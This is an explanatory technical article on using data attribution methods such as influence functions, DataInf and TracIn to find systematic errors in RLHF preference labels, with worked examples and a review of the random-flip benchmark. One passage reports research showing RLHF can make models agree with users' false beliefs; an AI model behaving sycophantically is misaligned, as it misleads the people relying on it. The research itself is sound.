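# Can data attribution find systematic errors in human preference labels?

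## Preference labels and what counts as an error in them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged to be better. Developers of large language models collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

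Some preference labels are wrong, and rereading all of them is too expensive. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, which could let people recheck only the examples with suspicious scores. Its best-known tool, the influence function, uses gradients and curvature to estimate how a loss would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Researchers usually test such tools by flipping a share of the labels at random and counting how many of the flips the tool finds. Real annotators' errors form patterns that random flips lack, because annotators have habits and some pairs of responses mislead nearly everyone.

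### From a comparison to a label

In the mouse-tracking study *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), three people judged each pair of responses. They saw a prompt and the two responses, in random left-right order, and decided which response was more helpful. Many projects also ask how much better it is. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no option for a tie. When several people judge the same pair, developers commonly keep the majority vote, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard practice.

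A single ranking can also produce many labels. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise labels, so one careless ranking can add dozens of related errors to the data.

Those contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. People are also inconsistent with themselves. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that a single label is weak evidence of a person's preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of 40,476 samples, filtered out outlying annotations and samples with high disagreement. Such a filter can catch a mistake that one annotator makes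 alone, but not one that all the annotators share.

### How a reward model learns from labels

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Call the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one the margin. Then

P(annotator prefers the chosen response) = σ(margin), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

and training minimises the average of −log σ(margin) over all the labels.

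Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The margin is 1, the probability σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the label is flipped, the margin becomes −1, the probability falls to 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. The slope of the loss has size 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.27 for the original label and 0.73 for the flipped one. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore has a larger effect on those scores in training than a label that agrees, and the difference grows as the scores move apart. When the scores differ by 4, the slope has size 0.02 for the label that agrees and 0.98 for the one that contradicts them.

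The formula has no term for the person who made the label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, with no annotator effects, among the model's assumptions, and adds that these assumptions often do not hold in practice.

### Wrong by which reference?

A label is wrong only relative to some reference, such as the annotator's own considered judgement, the written guidelines, an expert, or the majority of annotators.

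The standards for judging a label can conflict on a single pair. One prompt in the data that Zhang and colleagues studied asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and the other offers some. Suppose an annotator prefers the second because it answers the question, and still does a week later. Suppose also that three out of four colleagues agree, but a veterinary behaviourist does not. The label is right by the annotator's own judgement and the majority's, but wrong by the expert's. Guidelines could support either judgement. The InstructGPT researchers prioritised helpfulness when they collected training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness in their final evaluations, so the same label might be correct in one dataset and an error in the other.

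The right reference for checking labels depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. If annotators extend the designers' judgement to new cases, their labels should be checked against the designers' answers. If they provide evidence about facts, expertise matters, and agreement between annotators is a good sign. If they have authority as representatives of the public, there is no external correct answer to check against, and disagreement is expected and need not be an error.

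None of the references stands quite still:

- **Own judgement.** Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between responses and then, on 200 trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. In 91% of those trials they did not notice. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to Venus, and then defended the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. The participants no longer had both responses in view, so a fresh comparison is probably a better test of considered judgement than a request for reasons.
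- **Guidelines.** For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company compared the views of over 1,000 people with its written rules for model behaviour. The two largely agreed, and the company adopted changes from the disagreements. A label that broke the old rules may satisfy the new ones.
- **Majority.** Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

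Disagreement with expert work doesn't reliably show that a label is wrong, either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that most annotators preferred a model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written reference summaries in 96% of comparisons, although the model largely copied whole sentences. These preferences look mistaken if the labels are meant to reward paraphrase, but they look better if the goal is accuracy, since 26 of 30 copied summaries were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model that paraphrased.

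Even a fixed reference may give each label a probability rather than identify a single correct one. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) therefore call a label wrong when its true probability falls below a chosen threshold. If 70% of competent annotators would prefer response A, a label for B has a probability of 0.3, which makes it an error at a threshold of 0.4 but acceptable at 0.2.

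### Four patterns of error

Once we have a reference, we need to know where the errors fall. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into three parts, which come from the example, the annotator's stable tendencies, and variation from one sitting to the next. The first two parts can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. If both are absent, the errors are uniform random flips, and every label is equally likely to be wrong. In the other three cases the errors are systematic, because the chance of a mistake depends on the example, the annotator or both. Statisticians have formal models for each case, but the rows below illustrate them with made-up numbers. In every row, 10% of all labels are wrong, assuming ten annotators share the pairs equally and at random.

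| Case | Chance of error depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random flips | nothing | 10% for everyone on every pair |
| Annotator-specific error | who labels | 55% for one annotator, 5% for the other nine |
| Instance-dependent noise | what the pair contains | 30% on the fifth of pairs whose worse response is longer, 5% on the rest |
| Both together | who labels, and what | 55% for five annotators on that same fifth of pairs, 5% otherwise |

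The choice of reference can move an error from one row to another. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 items on which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, the chance of error varied mainly between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, against 0.30 between annotators). When they instead counted only the labels that annotators themselves rejected two months later, the standard deviation between items fell to 0.05 and the one between annotators rose to 1.19. Four annotators are too few to estimate that last figure precisely, but the reversal is clear.

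### Why a pattern does more damage

The table shows what a reward model learns in each case. Suppose that one response in every pair is better by the same amount, that longer responses are not better for being longer, and that the reward model scores only quality and length. Suppose also that the better response is the longer one in the other four-fifths of pairs. With enough data, training brings σ(margin) to the share of labels that favour the better response.

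Under uniform flips that share is 0.90 for every pair, so the margin is log(0.90/0.10), or 2.20, whichever response is longer, and length adds nothing to the reward. The reward model's margins are smaller than they should be, but it ranks every pair correctly.

Under instance-dependent noise, the share of labels that prefer the better response is 0.70 when the worse response is longer and 0.95 otherwise, which gives reward margins of 0.85 and 2.94. The reward model can fit both margins only by adding about 1.05 points to the longer response's score. It then gives the longer of two equally good responses a 0.74 probability of being preferred, although the overall label error rate is still 10%.

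For this reward model, the other two rows are duplicates. Annotator-specific error leaves the share at 0.90 everywhere and does no more harm than uniform flips, and the combined case produces exactly the same length bonus as instance-dependent noise.

Experiments broadly support this. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four datasets and judged reward models unaffected until 30–40% of labels were wrong, although with 30% flipped, one model kept only 78.9% of its peak accuracy on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 instead of reversing. Wu has since found that much of the harm doesn't show up in accuracy. The average margin of a small reward model had halved once 16.3% of labels were wrong, and that of a larger one once 32.6% were. The harm also depended on which labels were flipped. Reversing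 the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the highest left it largely intact.

Label errors that depend on the example are not necessarily harmful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used noisy labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, under which close pairs flip more often than clear ones. This changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend being tested still held. Noise of this kind never makes the worse response the more likely winner, and it favours no particular feature. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which offers a hypothesis and no measurements, states more generally that independent effects centred on a stable preference fade as labels accumulate, whereas a persistent push in one direction can survive aggregation.

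A small share of biased labels may be enough to bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built pairs of responses that were identical except that one used a list, and labeled the one with the list as better. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the training data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. However, they had first removed every other pair containing lists, so no other examples could counteract the biased labels. Ordinary data might dilute the effect.

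Training the language model against the reward model can then make the fault worse. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that even weak optimisation makes the model agree with users' false beliefs more often if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones.

### How to score a detector

A detector ranks labels from most to least suspect. Here are two detectors applied to ten labels, three of them wrong (W) and seven right (R):

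| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | W | W | R | R | R | R | W | R | R | R |
| Detector B | W | R | R | W | W | R | R | R | R | R |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong label above a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong and seven right labels make 21 such pairs. Detector A ranks the wrong label higher in 7 + 7 + 3 of them and detector B in 7 + 5 + 5, so both score 17/21, or 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. Precision at the top is the share of wrong labels among those ranked most suspect. In the first three places it is 67% for A and 33% for B. A team that has time to recheck only three labels should therefore prefer A, even though both detectors have the same AUROC.

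AUROC also requires knowing every wrong label, which is rarely possible with real data. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people review the 100 labels that their method ranked as most suspect in Anthropic's original data. The reviewers judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. These counts give the precision among the top-ranked labels, but not an AUROC. Experiments with planted flips avoid this problem by counting every original label as right and every flipped label as wrong. However, the random sample suggests that some original labels are wrong, and a detector that flags them is penalized for it.

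Uniform random flips are the easiest errors to plant, but we don't yet know whether a detector that finds them will also find the errors in the other three rows of the table. The length example gives one reason to doubt it. When the worse response is longer, a wrong label has a loss of 2.30 under uniform flips, but only 1.20 once the reward model has learned the length bonus.

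## How attribution methods score a preference label

The direct way to measure how much one preference label shaped a reward model is to retrain the model without that label and compare the results, but doing this for each of 100,000 labels would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions instead use a formula to estimate the effect of removing a label. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from robust statistics to modern machine learning.

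### From extra weight to influence

Write θ for the reward model's parameters, L(z, θ) for its loss on label z, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n training labels. Training finds the parameters θ* that minimise R. Now give one label z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. The parameters shift by some amount Δ, which Koh and Liang work out as follows:

1. At the new minimum the gradient of the new objective is zero, so ∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0.
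2. When ε is small, Δ is small too, and ∇R(θ* + Δ) is close to ∇R(θ*) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
3. ∇R(θ*) is zero because θ* was the old minimum. Dropping the tiny terms that multiply ε by Δ leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).
4. This shift changes the loss on another label z′ by about ∇L(z′, θ*) · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

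influence of z on z′ = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive influence means that upweighting z raises the loss on z′, so z is harmful to z′. Removing z lowers its weight by 1/n, which changes the loss on z′ by about −1/n times the influence.

### Residual and leverage

Training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, so the formula takes a simple form. If m is the margin, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − σ(m)) ∇m. Substituting this for both labels gives

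influence of z on z′ = −(1 − σ(m′)) (1 − σ(m)) ∇m′ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇m.

Self-influence is the case where z′ is z itself. Extra weight on a label always lowers that label's own loss, so the formula never gives a positive value here, and researchers usually drop the minus sign:

self-influence of z = (1 − σ(m))² × ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇m

The squared factor contains the residual, 1 − σ(m), which is both the size of the loss's slope and the probability the reward model gives to the rejected response being preferred. The other factor is the pair's leverage, or how easily its label can change its own margin. Leverage is high when the two responses differ in a way that few other pairs do, because few other labels constrain the parameters that affect the margin.

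Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of ∇m, but the leverage stays the same because ∇m appears in it twice. For a given reward model, a wrong label therefore differs from a right one on the same pair only in its residual, and leverage can amplify that difference.

Both factors can be calculated for the earlier length example. It has 1,000 labels, 10% of them wrong because of uniform random flips. The better response is longer in 800 pairs and shorter in 200. The responses in every pair differ by one unit in quality and one in length. The reward model has one parameter for quality and one for length, and its margin m is 2.20 for right labels and −2.20 for wrong ones. With two parameters and two kinds of pair, the model can fit each kind separately. The leverage is therefore 1 divided by the product of σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) and the share of pairs of that kind, where σ(m)(1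 − σ(m)) is 0.09.

| Label | Count | Residual | Leverage | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, longer response better | 720 | 0.1 | 13.9 | 0.14 |
| Wrong, longer response better | 80 | 0.9 | 13.9 | 11.25 |
| Right, shorter response better | 180 | 0.1 | 55.6 | 0.56 |
| Wrong, shorter response better | 20 | 0.9 | 55.6 | 45.00 |

All the wrong labels have the same loss, 2.30, but those on the rarer kind of pair have four times the self-influence of the others. This example is small enough to check by retraining. According to the table, removing one wrong label from the rarer pairs should raise the loss on that label by 45/1,000, or 0.045. After the removal, 19 of the remaining 199 labels on such pairs are wrong, so the retrained model gives the removed label a probability of 0.0955 and a loss of 2.349, an actual rise of 0.046.

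### With and without a validation set

Self-influence requires no trusted data, but it can't distinguish a harmful label from an unusual one. In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) explain that an example may score high because its label is wrong, but also because it is ambiguous, unlike the rest of the data, or hard to learn.

Validation influence adds up a label's influence on every label in a trusted validation set. It has a sign, so it can separate labels that hurt from labels that help, but it depends on what the validation set contains. Suppose the validation set in the length example contains one correct label, on a pair whose shorter response is better. A wrong training label on that kind of pair scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 55.6 = +5.0, and a right one scores −0.56. Every label on the other kind of pair scores zero, right or wrong. Min and colleagues therefore recommend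 building the validation set around the error you want to find. To look for a bias towards long responses, they used validation pairs in which the shorter response had won.

Papers differ in the sign they give these scores. A positive score marks a harmful example in the work of Koh and Liang, in that of Min and colleagues, and in everything below. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) instead gives positive scores to helpful examples.

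### Making the formula affordable

The obstacle is computing H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian. Min and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. That still left 42 million trainable parameters, so the Hessian would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ entries and need 7 petabytes just to store.

Large networks also violate the derivation's assumptions, because training usually stops before reaching a minimum and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it can be inverted.

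Conjugate gradient avoids forming the Hessian matrix H. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) applied it to a reward model with about 1.2 million LoRA parameters. For each validation label with gradient g, they started with x at zero and improved it step by step until it came close enough to satisfying (H + λI)x = g. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which software can compute with two rounds of backpropagation (the procedure that calculates gradients). They estimated each product from 20 training labels. The influence of any training label z is then −x · ∇L(z). They solved for x separately for each of 100 validation labels, although the formula is linear in g, so one solution for the average gradient would in principle give the same ranking.

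DataInf removes the repeated steps. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, first replace H with the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training label i. The two agree on average if the model's predicted probabilities are correct. In the length example they agree exactly, because the average squared residual is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The researchers then treat each layer of the network separately and swap the order of averaging and inverting:

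(average of gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ average of (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The swap isn't exact even for ordinary numbers. The average of 1 and 3 has the inverse 0.50, while the average of their inverses is 0.67. However, each matrix on the right has a simple known inverse, so the whole score reduces to dot products. If v is the average gradient over the validation set, the influence of label k within one layer is

(1/λ) × [average over i of (v·gᵢ)(gᵢ·gₖ) / (λ + gᵢ·gᵢ) − v·gₖ].

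The last term measures how well label k agrees with the validation set. The average before it discounts agreement along directions that many training labels share. For 4,500 examples in a text-classification task, DataInf took 13 seconds, while the exact calculation took over three hours. On another text-classification task, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact scores, compared with 0.50 for a method that ignores curvature.

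Min and colleagues would have needed 15.6 terabytes to store the gradients for 100,000 labels, so they compressed each one with OPORP (one permutation, one random projection). OPORP shuffles a gradient's 42 million entries, multiplies each by +1 or −1 at random, divides them into 65,536 equal bins and adds up each bin. Every gradient gets the same shuffle and the same signs. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, products of matching entries therefore keep their original sign, while products of unrelated entries get random signs and tend to cancel, which leaves the result close to the original dot product. Storage fell to 24.4 gigabytes. The compression took 11.1 hours and the scoring 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf alone. In their experiment on flattering responses, the compressed and uncompressed scores had a correlation of 0.93.

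Gradient similarity replaces H with the identity matrix, leaving −∇L(z′) · ∇L(z). The leverage becomes the squared norm of ∇m. In the length example, that norm is the same for every pair, so all wrong labels receive the same score and the fourfold difference disappears. TracIn also ignores curvature, but it combines the dot products from several checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training), so it doesn't need the model to have reached a minimum. Bejan and colleagues write TracIn as an average over checkpoints, with the opposite sign from the one used here.

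EK-FAC describes curvature compactly by building on K-FAC, which represents each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 281 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 34 million in total. EK-FAC keeps the directions these matrices define but remeasures how much the gradients vary along each one (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025). *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

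TRAK, introduced in 2023, and the later TrackStar work with compressed gradients too. TrackStar estimates curvature from the way the compressed gradients vary together.

| Method | Main cost | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | Many Hessian products for each validation gradient | Precision, through early stopping and sampling |
| DataInf | At least two gradient passes over the data | Curvature between layers; the correct order of averaging and inverting |
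| DataInf with OPORP | One gradient pass and 256 KB per label | The same, plus some precision in every dot product |
| EK-FAC | Two passes to fit the curvature, then one to score | Curvature between layers; some detail within each layer |
| TracIn | One gradient pass per checkpoint | All curvature |
| Gradient similarity | One gradient pass | All curvature |

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes another source of error in EK-FAC. The method estimates curvature using labels sampled from the model's own predictions, usually only one per input to save time.

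### Cheaper scores

All these methods have alternatives that need no gradients, such as the training loss, the margin m and EL2N (the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label). These three scores are interchangeable for preference labels, although George and colleagues treat them as separate signals in their survey of ways to find wrong labels. With only two responses to choose from, the loss is −log σ(m), the model's confidence in the label is σ(m), and EL2N is √2 × (1 − σ(m)). Each depends only on the margin, so on one trained reward model they produce the same ranking and the same AUROC. Self-influence can outperform them only if leverage helps identify wrong labels.

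Entropy, which measures how undecided the model is between the two responses, is a weaker alternative. Its value is the same whichever response the annotator chose, so it can't directly indicate a wrong label.

A greater weakness of these scores is that a reward model can memorise wrong labels. If training continues long enough to fit a wrong label, the margin becomes positive, the loss falls to that of a correct label, and the residual in the self-influence formula shrinks.

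The area under the margin method avoids this by adding up a label's margin throughout training. Suppose a wrong label has margins of −1.5, −1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 after four passes through the data, and a right one has 0.5, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.0. Their final margins are equal, but their totals are 0 and 6. TracIn has a similar advantage because it uses early checkpoints.

Confident learning uses cross-validation instead, so the model that scores a label has never trained on it. It also estimates how often annotators mistake one class for another. These estimates are less useful for preference labels, where the classes are "left response" and "right response" in random order, than for classes such as cats and dogs.

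Cross-validation and self-influence are closely related, because the loss on a label the model was not trained on is roughly the label's training loss plus its self-influence divided by n. In the length example, a wrong label on the rarer pairs has a training loss of 2.303, and leaving it out of training adds 0.045. Cross-validation measures the total by training a few extra models, while self-influence estimates the added part from a single model.

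### Stability between training runs

A score is of little use for checking labels if retraining the model changes it. Bejan and colleagues fine-tuned a question-answering model twice, changing the batch size, data order and starting weights between runs. The self-influence scores from the two runs had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the method and layers used, and the top tenth of the two rankings overlapped by 78–88%. On a very noisy translation dataset, the overlap was only 41–65%, so a team rechecking the top tenth could see half its list change between runs.

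Influence between different examples appears to be far less stable than self-influence. Bejan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the rank correlation between runs stayed below 0.07 and the overlap never exceeded 33%. The formula may explain this, since self-influence is a squared quantity and can't change sign, while the influence of one label on another is a sum of positive and negative terms that may nearly cancel. A validation set with many labels should average out some of this instability.

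Self-influence rankings became less stable when Bejan and colleagues changed the model's size or attention mechanism, so scores from a small reward model may not carry over to a large one.

### Accuracy on large language models

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining. For a 2,616-parameter image classifier that had not fully converged, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. Language models are millions of times larger, and researchers disagree about whether the method works at that scale.

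*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) concluded that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. They then checked whether the training example with the most influence on a harmful response was itself harmful. For Llama 2, it was harmful at most 7.3% of the time with DataInf, gradient similarity or LiSSA, an older iterative method. Picking at random would have given 8%. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts gave 97.7%.

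They proposed three causes. First, damping can make the inverse Hessian so close to a multiple of the identity matrix that the curvature has almost no effect. Second, fine-tuning may never converge to a minimum. Third, changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless data moved the parameters of Llama 2 equally far, although only the harmful data made it unsafe. The third argument is the weakest, because influence on a loss depends on the direction of the movement as well as its size.

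A method can also score well on the test by finding similar texts, which is a different task from finding wrong labels. A method that compares only the texts would treat two nearly identical pairs with opposite labels as similar, even though one of the labels is probably wrong.

Studies conflict on whether accounting for curvature helps, even on the same data. Using arithmetic problems, Kwon and colleagues measured the share of examples ranked most helpful that were of the same type as the test problem. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the share was 99.6% for DataInf and 25.8% for gradient similarity. On a comparable measure, Li and colleagues found about 85% for both methods with the 7-billion-parameter version. The model and implementation may therefore matter as much as the formula.

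In later controlled experiments, *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) found that the more accurately a method approximated curvature, the better it predicted the effects of retraining. The exact Hessian did best, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC. This suggests that approximation error, the first cause that Li and colleagues proposed, can be at least partly corrected.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high-scoring examples are the ones a model learned from. They trained language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (word pieces), with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction, and looked for those sentences among the ten highest-scoring ones. With the best method, they made up 86% of the top ten for one construction but only 30% for another, and sentences stating a fact made up at most 35%. K-FAC was the most consistent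 method and gradient similarity the weakest. Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested this kind of help by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. Removing the most influential sentences harmed grammatical accuracy more than removing an equal number at random. The study also describes two limits of influence functions. They approximate how the finished model would respond to a nudge while staying close to its current predictions and weights, which differs from the effect of retraining without an example. They may also miss the influence of examples that teach the same thing, when only removing the whole group has a visible effect.

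Sindlinger and colleagues scale every gradient to the same length so that a few examples with very large gradients can't dominate the ranking. This scaling doesn't suit the search for wrong preference labels, because it would cancel the residual and give every label the same self-influence.

Evidence from reward models themselves is limited. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found that influence functions and gradient similarity largely agreed on which labels were most harmful, yet removing the worst 10% seemed to help only when influence functions chose them. The gain was 1.5% on a test set of 1,000 pairs and was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show which method is better. Min and colleagues couldn't check their approximate scores against exact ones, because calculating exact scores for an 8-billion-parameter reward model is infeasible. They instead tested whether their approximation found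 the errors they had planted.

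## The standard test with random label flips

Researchers usually run the random-flip test of an attribution method in four steps:

1. Take a labelled dataset and assume that every label in it is right.
2. Choose a fixed share of the examples at random, usually 10% or 20%, and give each a wrong label.
3. Train a model on the altered data and score every training example.
4. Rank the examples from most to least suspect, and count the planted errors as you go down the list.

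Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are flipped and a detector ranks 80 of them among the 200 most suspect. A reviewer who checks those 200 also reads 120 correct labels, so precision is 40%. Checking 200 labels at random would find about 20 flips, and a perfect detector would rank all 100 first. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports a similar result, in which checking the 20% of handwritten digits with the highest self-influence uncovered over 80% of the planted errors.

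That experiment assigned random labels, which may not all have been wrong. If a random label can match the original, about one in ten will when there are ten classes, and about half will when there are two. Preference data typically has two classes, so a "20% noise rate" could mean that only 10% of the labels are wrong.

### How the test took shape

Koh and Liang used the test for influence functions in 2017. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) reused their spam emails to compare a new method with their published results. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) used the test for Data Shapley, which values an example by the average change in accuracy when it is added to training sets of different sizes. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used it to introduce TracIn. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang,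 Liang and colleagues, 2023) included it in a public benchmark of eleven methods, with a leaderboard, and Kwon and colleagues used it for DataInf later that year.

| Work | Data | Labels changed | New label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | 4,147 emails, spam or not | 10% | The other class | Self-influence found flips sooner than training loss or random checks |
| Ghorbani and Zou | 3,000 emails; 1,000 flower photos; 1,000 clothing images | 20%; 10%; 10% | The other class for emails and clothing; not specified for flowers | Data Shapley found flips soonest; leave-one-out retraining was close to random on two of the three |
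| Garima and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photos; MNIST digits | 10% | The wrong class that a trained model scored highest | On CIFAR-10, TracIn found over 80% in the first fifth of the list; the other methods found under 50% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Nine datasets, 1,000 training examples from each | 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% | A different class | Data-OOB did best; "influence function" was close to random |
| Kwon and colleagues | Four GLUE text-classification tasks | 20% | The other class | DataInf beat gradient similarity and LiSSA, and roughly matched the exact formula |

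The spam result is encouraging for influence functions. The model was a logistic regression with two classes, so self-influence differed from training loss only through leverage, which must have helped. The TracIn and DataInf experiments compared attribution methods only with each other, so they don't show whether either method beats sorting the labels by loss, which takes far less compute.

The label flips in TracIn's test were only partly random. Garima and colleagues wanted "to simulate the real world mislabelling errors", so they first trained a model on the correct labels, then gave 10% of the images the wrong class that this model ranked highest. A cat was therefore more likely to be relabelled as a dog than as a truck. An image's content determined which wrong label it got, but apparently not whether it got one. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* states the same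 aim in almost the same words, but its experiment picks the wrong class at random.

This refinement isn't possible with preference labels, because a choice between two responses has only one wrong answer. Researchers can therefore make the test more realistic only by changing which labels they flip.

TracIn's large lead probably also comes partly from its use of early checkpoints. The influence functions used only the fully trained network, which matched 99.6% of its training labels and so had memorised nearly all the wrong ones.

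OpenDataVal reported a poor result for influence functions, but it did not use the gradient formula. Jiang and colleagues trained 1,000 models on random 70% samples of the data, then compared the average validation accuracy of models trained with and without each example. With only 100 validation examples, the effect of one label in 1,000 was probably too small to measure. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) used the gradient formula in *dattri*, a software library for data attribution, and found that it performed much better than random on a logistic regression.

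The benchmark's best-performing method, Data-OOB, doesn't need gradients. It trains many models on random resamples of the data and checks how often the models that weren't trained on an example predict its label, much as cross-validation does. On one physics dataset with 20% of labels flipped, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of flips found) was 0.65. The next-best method scored 0.53, and random values scored 0.29.

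### Why researchers still use it

Random flips remain common in recent work. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) flips 10% of the training labels at random and reports the AUROC of self-influence. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) also mislabels 10% on purpose. *Integrated Influence* (2025) uses the same rate on 1,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photos, where every method tested had a similar AUROC. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) introduces random errors too.

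A few recent experiments depart from the standard test. The detection task in *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, is to find unsafe training examples instead of flipped labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) flipped labels in one direction only, relabeling 20% of the nines in a set of fours and nines as fours. It scored each label by its average influence on misclassified test images. A single threshold on this score flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.40% of the others. The nines to relabel were still chosen at random.

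The test is popular partly because it needs only one training run. The main alternative is to check whether attribution scores predict what happens when a model is retrained on different data. For that check, *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* uses 50 random halves of the training set, with a training run for each, and Deng and colleagues note that some evaluations need hundreds or thousands of runs. With planted flips, the experimenter also knows exactly which labels were changed, and the result is a single number that is easy to compare across papers.

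There are also few other ways to test data attribution methods. Deng and colleagues name two common practical tests, finding wrong labels and selecting good training data. They left the second out of their benchmark because a recent study had found it problematic. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that there are few quantitative ways to measure whether influence scores are useful.

### What the test measures

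Suppose ten pairs of responses differ in the same way, and the same kind of response is better in all ten. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 7,000. A flipped label therefore almost always contradicts most of the labels on similar pairs, and a model that learns from those labels will predict the opposite label.

Random errors also have little in common with one another. According to *Integrated Influence*, self-influence finds them because no other example helps the model fit a flipped label, so the model has to learn it mostly from the flipped example itself. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* similarly identifies disagreement with neighbours as the strongest sign of a wrong label.

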